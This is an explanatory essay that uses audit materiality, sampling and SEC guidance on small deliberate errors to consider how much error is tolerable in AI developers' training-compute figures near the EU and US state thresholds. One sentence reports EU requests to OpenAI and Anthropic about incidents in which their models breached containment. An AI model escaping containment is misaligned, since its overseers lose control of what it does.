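# Audit materiality and sampling as a model for tolerable error in AI training-compute claims

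## What auditors check, and what a compute threshold asks

A financial audit is an examination of an organisation's accounts by an accountant independent of the people who prepared them. The auditor gives a written opinion, which investors, lenders and others use to decide how far to trust the accounts. A compute threshold is a much newer tool, a number in an artificial intelligence (AI) law that marks how much computation a developer can use to train a model before extra duties apply. Both start from figures calculated by the party with a stake in them. Auditors had to settle long ago how large an error in such figures can be before it matters, while AI regulators have only begun to face that problem.

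### The audit

Suppose a wholesaler's customers owe it $2,000,000 at year-end on 1,000 unpaid invoices. Management prepares the accounts, which list the $2,000,000 as an asset. The auditor tests the accounts rather than preparing them again. The 1,000 invoices are the population, the full set of items about which the auditor wants to reach a conclusion. The auditor picks some of the invoices, compares each with the shipping records, and may write to the customers to ask what they owe.

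If a company records an invoice at $5,400 but shipped goods worth $4,500, the $900 gap is a misstatement, a difference between what a record reports and what it should report. The term applies whether a clerk mistyped the price or a manager inflated it to improve the year's profit. It also covers omissions. If the bookkeeper never entered a $3,000 sale, the accounts contain a $3,000 misstatement, and checking the 1,000 listed invoices won't reveal it.

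At the end of the audit, the auditor weighs the errors that management has not corrected and gives an opinion. In the ordinary, favourable case, the auditor gives a "clean" opinion, which states that the accounts present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions that people make on the basis of the accounts, and $900 in $2,000,000 almost certainly could not. The auditor can therefore give a clean opinion while knowing that the $900 error remains uncorrected.

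When the accounts fail the test, the auditor issues one of three other kinds of opinion. A qualified opinion means the accounts are fair except for a particular matter, which the auditor describes. An adverse opinion means the errors are both material and so widespread that the accounts as a whole are not fair. If the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge, and the possible errors are just as serious, the auditor disclaims an opinion. In each case the auditor is judging the accounts as a whole, not certifying that a given invoice is right.

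### Why laws count computation

AI laws measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. A model's training compute is the total number of operations counted toward its training, and each law has its own definition of what to count.

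That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which manufacturers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the A100, an Nvidia AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's law, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or a little over 1,000 for a year. Real chips run below their rated speed, so the developer would need more chips or more time.

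Legislators want to cover the models capable enough to do serious harm, but capability is hard to measure, particularly before a model exists, so they use compute as a proxy. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data, and better prediction tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that outsiders such as the companies renting out the chips can check it, and that it rises with cost, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission gives the simpler reason that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily.

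The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. Heim and Koessler accept that some high-compute models pose little danger, that some low-compute models may pose a lot, and that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. They also discuss a critique by Hooker, who doubts that compute tracks risk and warns that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. They propose that regulators use the threshold only as a first filter to choose which models to look at, then use closer tests to decide which safeguards each model needs. This seems right as policy, but a filter written into a statute still needs an exact cutoff.

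### The thresholds and what they trigger

The EU's AI Act has its edge in Article 51(2). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model that has them falls into the class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". (The guidelines also use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all, but that figure is only indicative and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions.)

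A provider whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. If the model is open source, the provider loses the exemption from some documentation duties that open-source providers otherwise get.

The notification period can start before training ends. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate the model's total compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. If the estimate falls short, the provider should keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life. A provider that reaches the threshold and fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and its duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the Commission finds out later.

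A provider whose model exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ can argue that the model does not belong among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and the Commission will consider how far over the threshold the model is. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk on other criteria. But the duty to notify depends only on whether the total is greater than 10²⁵.

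Three American states have chosen a figure ten times higher. In SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use nearly identical definitions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the figure for the Illinois Act as passed. Unlike the EU text, the state definitions mention integer operations, but this makes little difference for now because, as Heim and Koessler note, most training uses floating-point arithmetic.

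| Law | Threshold | Position in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
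| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (engrossed text) |

Only the EU and California thresholds are in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's act was signed on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The staggered Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

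Crossing 10²⁶ makes a company a "frontier developer". It must then publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Heavier duties, and the fines in the table, apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

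The state laws use both a revenue figure and a compute figure. Financial auditors routinely test revenue, but none of the three state texts requires anyone to test the compute figure, and the transparency report need not include it. In practice, each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the compute threshold.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an audit in the accountant's sense. Large frontier developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, and the engrossed text requires the auditor to work in a manner "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". These terms are familiar from accounting, but the auditor examines the developer's framework and published reports, not its count of operations.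 The duty also falls only on companies already over the threshold, so a company that puts its largest model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no auditor, even if that count is wrong.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the Act's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

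### Enforcement in Europe at the end of 2026

The Commission has sole authority to enforce the EU rules for general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office. Developers could not be fined for breaching these rules in the first year, but since 2 August 2026 they can be. The AI Office can now also demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published the week before that date. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), so a developer cannot safely withhold its compute records if the AI Office asks for them.

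It is uncertain whether the AI Office, with a unit of 36 people, will ask developers about their training-compute claims. Its known requests so far, described in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026), asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models breached containment. There is also no agreed technical standard to check a developer against. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

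The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which it adopts without reopening the whole law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher figure to spare their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes, at second hand, an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). No public report of a revision has followed, so the figure still appears to be 10²⁵.

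### A figure just under the line

The wholesaler's auditor could disregard the $900 because nobody's decision depended on it. Many compute figures can tolerate far larger errors for the same reason. If a developer reports that a model used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could be three times as high and the model would still be under the EU threshold.

A model reported at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has headroom, the distance between the reported figure and the limit, of 10²³ FLOP, or about 1% of the figure. If the developer has undercounted by 2%, it must notify the Commission and meet the obligations that follow. Heim and Koessler regard the exact method of counting as not critical, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is a fair point for a rough filter, since 1% is less than three days' growth at that pace, but it doesn't help a developer or regulator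 decide whether this model exceeds the limit.

The Commission's reporting rules are too coarse to separate figures just below the threshold from figures just above it. The guidelines require the compute figure in a notification to two significant figures, and at that precision 9.96 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵ both become 1.0 × 10²⁵, although only the second is over the 10²⁵ threshold. They also allow an estimate to be off by as much as 30%. An auditor can call accounts fair as a whole even when they contain known errors, but a compute figure is either over the threshold or not. The question is then how much error is tolerable in a figure of 9.9 × 10²⁴.

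## Materiality: how large an error has to be to matter

Auditors decide how much error is tolerable by asking who will rely on a figure and what decisions those people will base on it. They use percentages, most often 5% of profit, only to estimate how large an error would have to be to affect those decisions, so that they can plan their work.

### The reader's decision

*International Standard on Auditing 320* (ISA 320), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, treats an error as material if it "could reasonably be expected to influence" readers' economic decisions, either alone or combined with other errors. Auditors consider the needs of readers as a group, so a $900 error doesn't become material because one shareholder would have sold over it. Auditors may also assume that readers know a reasonable amount about business, study the accounts with some care, accept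 that some figures are estimates, and understand that the audit is only carried out to a level of materiality.

ISA 320 also covers audits of public bodies, where the main readers of the financial statements are often legislators and regulators. They may use the statements to make decisions that aren't economic, in which case the law helps determine what is material. A training-compute figure has this kind of reader, an official who must decide whether a model exceeds the threshold.

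American law takes a similar definition from two lawsuits. The first, the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), concerned a proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before a vote. National Industries owned 34% of TSC and proposed to buy the rest of the business in exchange for its own securities. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement left out facts about National's control of TSC and about the price. The appeals court had held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway had to show that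 the fact would have carried real weight in the decision, but not that anyone would have voted differently.

One of the disputed omissions concerned the premium that TSC's shareholders would receive over the market price of their shares, which the proxy statement called substantial. A holder of common stock could calculate a premium of 22% from the prices in the statement. The package included warrants (rights to buy National's shares at a fixed price) with a market price of $5.25 each. A bank had judged the offer fair, but it valued the warrants at only about $3.50 each. The premium was 14% using the bank's value and the share prices from when the companies set the terms. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hold that this gap was material as a matter of law and left the question for trial. The Court wanted to know how shareholders would have viewed the difference and could not determine that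 from the size of the gap, which might surprise an auditor used to working with percentages.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended the same test to share trading in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued for a bright-line rule that merger talks become material only once the two companies have agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected the rule, writing that "ease of application alone is not an excuse" for ignoring the purpose of the law, and that any rule that makes one fact decisive will catch too much or too little. It said courts should instead weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its likely magnitude. It also held that a false statement creates no liability if the misrepresented fact was insignificant. According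 to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, the Court also rejected a bright-line rule in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), where a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm from its product were material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk.

The two definitions differ slightly, since "could reasonably be expected to influence" is arguably a lower bar than a "substantial likelihood" that the reader would care. Neither contains a percentage, and American courts have rejected each shortcut that companies proposed. A compute threshold is the kind of bright line that the Court refused to draw in *Basic*, but legislators have drawn it, and anyone checking a compute figure has to accept it.

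### From a decision to an amount

An auditor needs an amount of money to decide how many invoices to check and which discrepancies to pursue, and the Supreme Court's "substantial likelihood" test does not provide one. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), since reissued as AS 2105, quotes the Court's test and then requires the auditor to express materiality for the accounts as a whole as "a specified amount".

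Suppose a manufacturer expects a pre-tax profit of $40 million. Its auditor first chooses a benchmark, a figure in the accounts that readers watch closely. For a company run for profit, this is often profit before tax. Revenue or gross profit may work better if profit swings widely from year to year, and if the company is financed entirely by debt, its lenders may care more about its assets. If a factory fire had wiped out most of this year's profit, the auditor could adjust the benchmark to a normal year's profit, based on past results.

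The auditor then applies a percentage to the benchmark. ISA 320 gives two examples, 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit body, and allows higher or lower figures where circumstances justify them. The percentage for profit is normally higher because profit is usually much smaller than revenue. For the manufacturer, 5% of its $40 million pre-tax profit gives a materiality of $2 million. If its revenue were $300 million, 1% of revenue would give $3 million, so the choice of benchmark alone can raise materiality by half.

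Some items need a lower limit of their own. Readers may care about errors far below $2 million in directors' pay or in deals between the company and its owners, often because the law leads them to expect exact disclosure. Auditors of a drug company may also set a lower limit for research spending.

The auditor then sets performance materiality, a lower amount used to plan the work. If the auditor looked only for single errors of $2 million or more, three errors of $0.8 million each, in sales, stock and wages, could all go unnoticed. If all three inflated profit, it would be overstated by $2.4 million. At 75% of materiality, performance materiality is $1.5 million. With this lower limit, the auditor tests more items and is more likely to find the $0.8 million errors. The remaining $0.5 million is an allowance for errors the tests miss.

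The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, has a name for the danger. In the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), aggregation risk is the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality. Write *U* for the errors that the auditor has found and management has not corrected, *D* for the errors that nobody has found, and *M* for materiality. Aggregation risk is then the probability that *U* + *D* > *M*. The auditor knows *U* but can never observe *D*, and can only do enough work to make a large *D* unlikely. The FRC stresses that no formula produces the right performance materiality. It depends on how well the auditor understands the company and on what kinds of error earlier audits turned up. A company with weak controls calls for a lower figure. (When the auditor comes to sample a particular set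 of records, performance materiality in turn guides the tolerable misstatement for that set.)

The lowest of the three amounts marks what is "clearly trivial". The auditor need not keep track of errors below it, because even added together they would not matter. The manufacturer's trivial level is $0.1 million, or 5% of materiality. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), or ISA 450, distinguishes "clearly trivial" from "not material". Trivial errors are of a smaller order of magnitude, and when in doubt the auditor treats an error as not trivial. The auditor must therefore record a $0.7 million error at the manufacturer, which is not material by size but is not trivial either.

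| Level | How the auditor sets it | Expected profit of $40m | Actual profit of $30m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality | 5% of pre-tax profit | $2.0m | $1.5m |
| Performance materiality | 75% of materiality | $1.5m | $1.125m |
| Clearly trivial | 5% of materiality | $0.1m | $0.075m |

The last column is there because auditors usually set materiality before the year's results are known. If the manufacturer earns $30 million instead of the $40 million it forecast, all three amounts fall by a quarter. The auditor must then consider whether the tests planned around the old amounts are still extensive enough. The auditor may also have to revise materiality after other news, such as a decision to sell a major part of the business.

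### Adding up the errors

The auditor keeps a running list of every misstatement that is not clearly trivial. Suppose the manufacturer's staff recorded $0.4 million of January's profit in December. Nobody disputes this, so under ISA 450 it is a factual misstatement. Management has also set aside $1 million for customers who won't pay, but the auditor thinks no reasonable estimate could be below $1.5 million. The $0.5 million difference is a judgmental misstatement. The auditor also finds errors in a sample of stock records and estimates that the full set overstates stock by $0.3 million, which is a projected misstatement. Together, these errors overstate the year's profit by $1.2 million.

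The auditor also has to ask how each error arose. If the January sales were recorded in December because of a fault in the accounting software, the same fault may have moved other sales too. The auditor can ask management to check the whole class of transactions and correct any errors, but must then test that class again for remaining errors.

ISA 450 obliges the auditor to report the listed errors to management and ask for corrections. If management refuses, the auditor has to find out why, since the reasons may reveal a bias in how management prepares the accounts. *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, compares the corrections that management recorded with those it waived in a large sample of audits inspected by the PCAOB. Waived corrections were associated with more material misstatements in the accounts and with incentives to meet or beat earnings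 targets. This correlation doesn't show that waiving corrections caused the misstatements, but it suggests that the errors companies choose to leave uncorrected are not a random selection.

If the manufacturer corrects nothing, its known errors total $1.2 million, which is $0.8 million below materiality. Once profit turns out to be $30 million, the gap shrinks to $0.3 million. The FRC tells auditors to rethink their plan when the total approaches materiality, because errors they haven't found could push the total past it. The auditor could test more records, or press management to correct the estimate for unpaid debts, which would reduce the known errors to $0.7 million.

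At the end of the audit, the auditor judges whether the remaining errors are material, individually and together. The $1.5 million is a guide, but a smaller error can still be material because of its nature. Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains this.

### What auditors do in practice

Firms give their staff internal guidance on all these percentages. Eilifsen and Messier (2015), in *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms*, compared the guidance of eight of the largest American firms and found it highly consistent on the benchmarks, the percentages applied to them, the step down from overall materiality and the trivial level. The firms differed in how they allow for undetected errors when they evaluate the ones they have found. This difference is serious because performance materiality exists to allow for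 undetected errors.

The British regulator's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (FRC, 2017) covered the guidance of eight firms and the files of 32 audits, and found much less agreement. For listed companies and others of public interest, three of the firms capped materiality at 5% of pre-tax profit, while four others allowed up to 10%. On a profit of £100 million, those caps are £5 million and £10 million. The gap was wider for audits that based materiality on net assets. With net assets of £500 million, one firm's cap was £5 million and several others' was £25 million.

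The firms also set performance materiality at different percentages of overall materiality, ranging from 40% to 90%. These choices compound, so for the $40 million manufacturer, the bottom of one firm's ranges (3%, then 40%) gives a performance materiality of $0.48 million, while the top of another's (10%, then 80%) gives $3.2 million. All eight firms used the same range for the trivial level, 0% to 5% of materiality.

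Guidance sets limits, and an audit team can choose any amount within them. American auditors rarely publish this amount, but they give it to the PCAOB when it inspects an audit. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, used these inspection documents to collect the amounts from 4,284 yearly audits of 2,150 companies between 2005 and 2015. Many were far from 5% of pre-tax income. The companies' income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in dollar materiality, with the weight on each depending on the company's circumstances. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper conclude that auditors do more than apply a rule of thumb. That seems fair, although the 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because any sensible method would give a large company a larger amount than a small one.

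Their second result matters more for setting a tolerance. Choudhary and colleagues worked out a normal range of materiality for each company and called amounts near the top of it "looser". Audits with looser materiality took fewer hours, cost less and led auditors to propose smaller corrections. In extreme cases, the companies were also more likely to restate their accounts (publish corrected versions) later. The PCAOB picks audits for inspection partly because it expects problems, so the pattern may be weaker among audits in general, though Choudhary and colleagues checked for this bias and were reassured. The results are consistent with a generous tolerance leading to less checking and letting more errors through.

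British auditors have to publish their materiality, so their practice can be surveyed. The 2017 review found that 5% was the most common percentage where auditors of FTSE 350 companies, the 350 largest on the London market, used a profit benchmark. The FRC's *Snapshot 2* (2023) covers 396 auditor's reports issued in 2021 for FTSE 350 companies and large companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms. For the 100 largest companies, auditors most often used an adjusted profit figure, such as profit before exceptional items (46% of reports). For the next 250, auditors used equity in 27% of reports, largely because that group contains many investment funds. Since 2015, profit had become less common as a benchmark and equity more common.

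Performance materiality in the 2021 reports was usually 75% of overall materiality, as in the manufacturer's case, but one firm used 50% in more than a third of its sampled reports. At 50%, that firm would plan the manufacturer's audit around $1 million, while most others would use $1.5 million, and the difference need not reflect anything about the manufacturer.

### Are the percentages arbitrary?

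The definition of materiality does not imply a 5% threshold, and respectable firms have allowed 10%. Auditors also have a commercial reason to choose a high figure, since it means less work. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2013) examined 26 audits at the six largest British firms and found that most teams had set materiality at the maximum their firm permitted, whatever risks they had identified. In more than a third of the audits, the company's directors did not list the chosen benchmark among their key financial measures, and none of the files explained why the auditor had picked it. Some teams failed to consider lowering materiality when results came in well below forecast.

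Defenders reply that the auditor's judgement has limits, and that other people can check it. ISA 320 requires the auditor to write down each amount, the factors behind it and any later revision. Under ISA 450, the file must also contain the trivial level, every error on the list, and the auditor's reasons for judging the uncorrected ones material or not. Inspectors can read the file and object, as they did in 2013. The company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, can object too. The 2017 review describes one committee that persuaded its auditor to lower materiality and paid a higher fee for the extra work.

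Publishing materiality figures adds another check, though people disagree about its value. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) cite a survey in which investors supported more disclosure about materiality. Dwyer (2022), in *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports*, records the worry that the figures might confuse readers who don't understand the concept. Some audit committees in the FRC's 2017 review had already used the published figures to compare their own auditor's materiality with the amounts set for competitors.

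Inspection appears to change behaviour. By 2017, four of the six firms in the earlier review had introduced lower thresholds for profit benchmarks. The firm that the FRC had considered the most aggressive in 2013 had become the most cautious in practice, using less than 5% in about half of its profit-based audits. But one of the other firms had extended its range upward, and inspectors still found that teams at three firms had used the top of the range without adequate justification. Seven of the eight firms in the 2017 review had also found faults with materiality in their own internal checks, including amounts set too high.

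So the reply answers the charge that auditors can pick any number they like, but it does much less to justify 5% in particular. Paperwork and inspection can hold an auditor to a convention, but they can't show that investors would ignore a 4% error in profit and act on a 6% one. Auditors need a convention because investors use the same profit figure for many different decisions, and there is no single value at which they would all change their minds. For a compute figure, the law sets that value. A 5% tolerance on a reported 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would allow an error of almost 5 × 10²³, about five times the distance to the EU threshold.

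## Small errors that change a legal outcome

In the 1990s, some American companies began to treat the 5% convention as an allowance. A manager who wanted slightly more profit could make a wrong entry, keep it under 5% and call it immaterial. Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, objected in 1998. The next year, his staff issued *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), known as SAB 99, in response. The bulletin is staff guidance, not a rule, according to the SEC's press release *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality* (1999). In the release, the chief accountant, Lynn Turner, said the bulletin broke no new ground.

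### Why 5% is only a first step

The SEC staff described a company that has overstated its net income by 4%, or two cents a share. Its managers and auditor conclude that the error is immaterial because no item in the accounts is wrong by more than 5%. The staff accepted using a percentage as a first step, but said that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

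The staff's reason comes from the Supreme Court's test in *TSC*. A reasonable investor considers an error together with everything else known about the company, so two errors of 4% can differ greatly in importance. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, had already declined in 1980 to set a general percentage threshold. It held that judging an error usually requires knowing the item and the circumstances as well as the size.

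The SEC staff listed nine circumstances that "may well" make a small error material. In four of them, the error moves the company across a threshold that matters to someone else. It may turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or affect whether the company complies with regulations or with the conditions of its loans (loan covenants). A small error may also be material if it raises managers' pay, conceals an unlawful transaction, masks a change in a trend, or affects a part of the business that is significant to the company's results.

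The remaining circumstance is how precisely the company can measure the item. A company can add up its unpaid bills almost exactly but can only estimate what a lawsuit will cost. An error that would be trivial in the lawsuit estimate may therefore be material in the bills.

Errors that cancel out can still be material. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same large amount, its profit is correct, but the accounts still mislead anyone who relies on the revenue figure.

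### Lines and headroom

Suppose a retailer with $300 million of revenue reports a profit of $0.3 million, but has overstated its stock by $0.5 million. It in fact lost $0.2 million. If the auditor has set materiality at 1% of revenue, or $3 million, the error is a sixth of that amount, yet it made a loss look like a profit.

Regulatory limits can make even smaller errors matter. American banks with more than $10 billion in assets face extra supervision. If a bank reports $9.99 billion, an error of just over $10 million, or about 0.1% of its assets, could mean that its true assets exceed the limit.

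The manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $40 million and materiality of $2 million has a bank loan with a covenant that requires a current ratio of at least 2.00. This ratio is current assets (cash, stock and other assets the company expects to turn into cash within a year) divided by current liabilities (what it must pay within a year). The manufacturer reports a ratio of 2.01.

| | Current assets | Current liabilities | Current ratio | Error as a share of pre-tax profit |
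|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $80.4m | $40.0m | 2.01 | – |
| If stock is $0.8m too high | $79.6m | $40.0m | 1.99 | 2% |
| If a $0.4m electricity bill is missing | $80.4m | $40.4m | 1.99 | 1% |

Either error puts the company in breach, although both are far below 5% of profit. The SEC staff gave the similar example of an inventory adjustment that is immaterial to pre-tax income but puts the company in default on its loan.

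The manufacturer's ratio is 0.01 above the minimum, and the auditor has to convert that margin into dollars to compare it with an error. With current assets *A*, current liabilities *L* and a minimum ratio *r*, the company can lose *A* − *rL* of current assets before it reaches the limit, which here is $80.4 million − 2 × $40 million = $0.4 million. Alternatively, it can add *A*/*r* − *L* of current liabilities, which is $0.2 million. The second amount is half the first because the company must hold two dollars of current assets for each dollar of current liabilities.

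A reader of the accounts may not care about $0.8 million of stock, but would care about the breach, because it usually lets the lender demand early repayment. If the manufacturer has a $30 million long-term loan from this bank, it would generally have to reclassify the loan as a current liability unless the bank waived the breach. With the stock corrected, its current ratio would be $79.6 million ÷ $70 million, or 1.14. The error has hidden the possibility that the company must repay $30 million at short notice.

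The same $0.8 million error would not affect compliance if the manufacturer had $104 million of current assets, because its ratio would be 2.60 and its headroom $24 million. The direction of the error also matters. If the manufacturer had understated its stock by $0.8 million, its true ratio would be 2.03, and it would comply on both the reported and the true ratio.

Headroom can even be smaller than the clearly trivial level, below which the auditor doesn't record errors. At a reported ratio of 2.001, the manufacturer could lose only $40,000 of current assets before reaching the limit, but the clearly trivial level is $100,000. An auditor using that level could find an error large enough to cause a breach and not record it, so the auditor needs to know about the covenant before choosing the thresholds.

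An error that crosses a threshold can still be immaterial. The auditor might reasonably judge it so if the bank had already agreed in writing to overlook a small breach. The SEC staff asked for a judgement on all the circumstances, not another mechanical test to replace the 5% rule.

### Errors made on purpose

The SEC staff separately addressed managers who deliberately make small misstatements because they believe anything immaterial is allowed. The staff considers that belief wrong for two reasons.

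First, intent is evidence that an error is material, although it does not make the error material by itself. A manager who deliberately overstates profit by 3% presumably expects investors to notice the difference. The staff also thought investors would want to know if managers were in effect choosing the margin of error in every profit figure.

Second, American law requires listed companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately "in reasonable detail", meaning enough detail to satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. This standard does not depend on materiality, so a false entry can be unlawful even if it is too small to influence any investor. To judge whether an uncorrected error breaks the rule, the staff look at its size, how it arose, what it would cost to correct, and how clear the accounting rule was. If the manufacturer's billing software produces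 $150,000 of scattered errors that would be expensive to trace, leaving them uncorrected may be reasonable. It would almost certainly be unreasonable to leave a false entry of the same amount that the finance director ordered to meet a profit forecast.

An auditor who finds an illegal act must make sure the company's audit committee knows about it, even if it is immaterial, unless it is clearly inconsequential. A deliberate misstatement may also require the auditor to reassess the risks of the audit, change the planned tests and consider resigning. This is sensible because a deliberate misstatement casts doubt on other figures from the same people, while an accidental error may affect only one entry. *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (Ho, 2024) reports a related example that Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, gave at a 2024 meeting. If an employee steals $50,000 from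 a company with $500 billion in assets, the loss is negligible, but the company should ask what else its controls would let someone steal.

Intent is hard to prove in practice. The SEC staff acknowledged that it is often difficult to tell a deliberate misstatement from an accidental one. A $0.8 million overstatement of inventory looks the same in the ledger whether a warehouse clerk miscounted or a manager inflated the figure to get the ratio above 2.00.

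### How managers defend their errors

A company that finds an error in old accounts and judges it immaterial can correct it without formally warning investors that the accounts were unreliable. SEC staff sometimes write to ask how the company reached that judgement, and the letters later become public. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) examines 108 of these exchanges about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In all of them, managers had initially judged the error immaterial.

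Many of the errors were well above 5% of earnings. In the 76 exchanges that compared the error with earnings, the median largest error was 23.7% of a period's earnings, and in three quarters of them it was at least 7.9%. Acito and colleagues also checked 154 misstated quarters and years against a separate database, and 51% were wrong by more than 5% of earnings. Sara Lee, one of the companies, sent the SEC a 13-page defence of errors that exceeded 5% of net income in several periods, and the SEC asked no further questions.

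Managers were generally open about these percentages. In about three exchanges in ten, they argued that the error looked large only because earnings in the period had been unusually low. This was often a fair point, since about half of the periods with errors above 5% had very low or near-zero earnings. But when Acito and colleagues compared 69 of these "low benchmark" claims with the company's results in other periods, they found 17% to 26% of them suspect, depending on the periods used. In 15 cases, the supposedly low figure was at or above the company's average for the previous three years. The SEC did not challenge any of the 69 claims.

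The SEC staff wrote SAB 99 to catch small errors that matter. In these letters, managers used qualitative arguments to excuse large errors, a use the bulletin does not address. The SEC usually accepted these arguments. It challenged 17 of the 108 explanations and openly disagreed with seven, then accepted the company's conclusion in four of those seven. The sample probably overstates how large such errors usually are, because the SEC tends to ask about bigger and more complicated ones. Still, the 5% limit was clearly applied much less strictly in these cases than the audit firms' manuals suggest.

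The letters are less informative about errors that cross a threshold. Eighty-six companies discussed loan covenants, and none admitted that the error had affected compliance. One company admitted an effect on regulatory compliance, and three said the error had turned a loss into a profit or a profit into a loss. These numbers may be low because companies whose errors had hidden a covenant breach treated them as material and formally restated their accounts, which would have kept them out of the sample. Companies may also have failed to mention breaches in the letters, which contain only their own answers.

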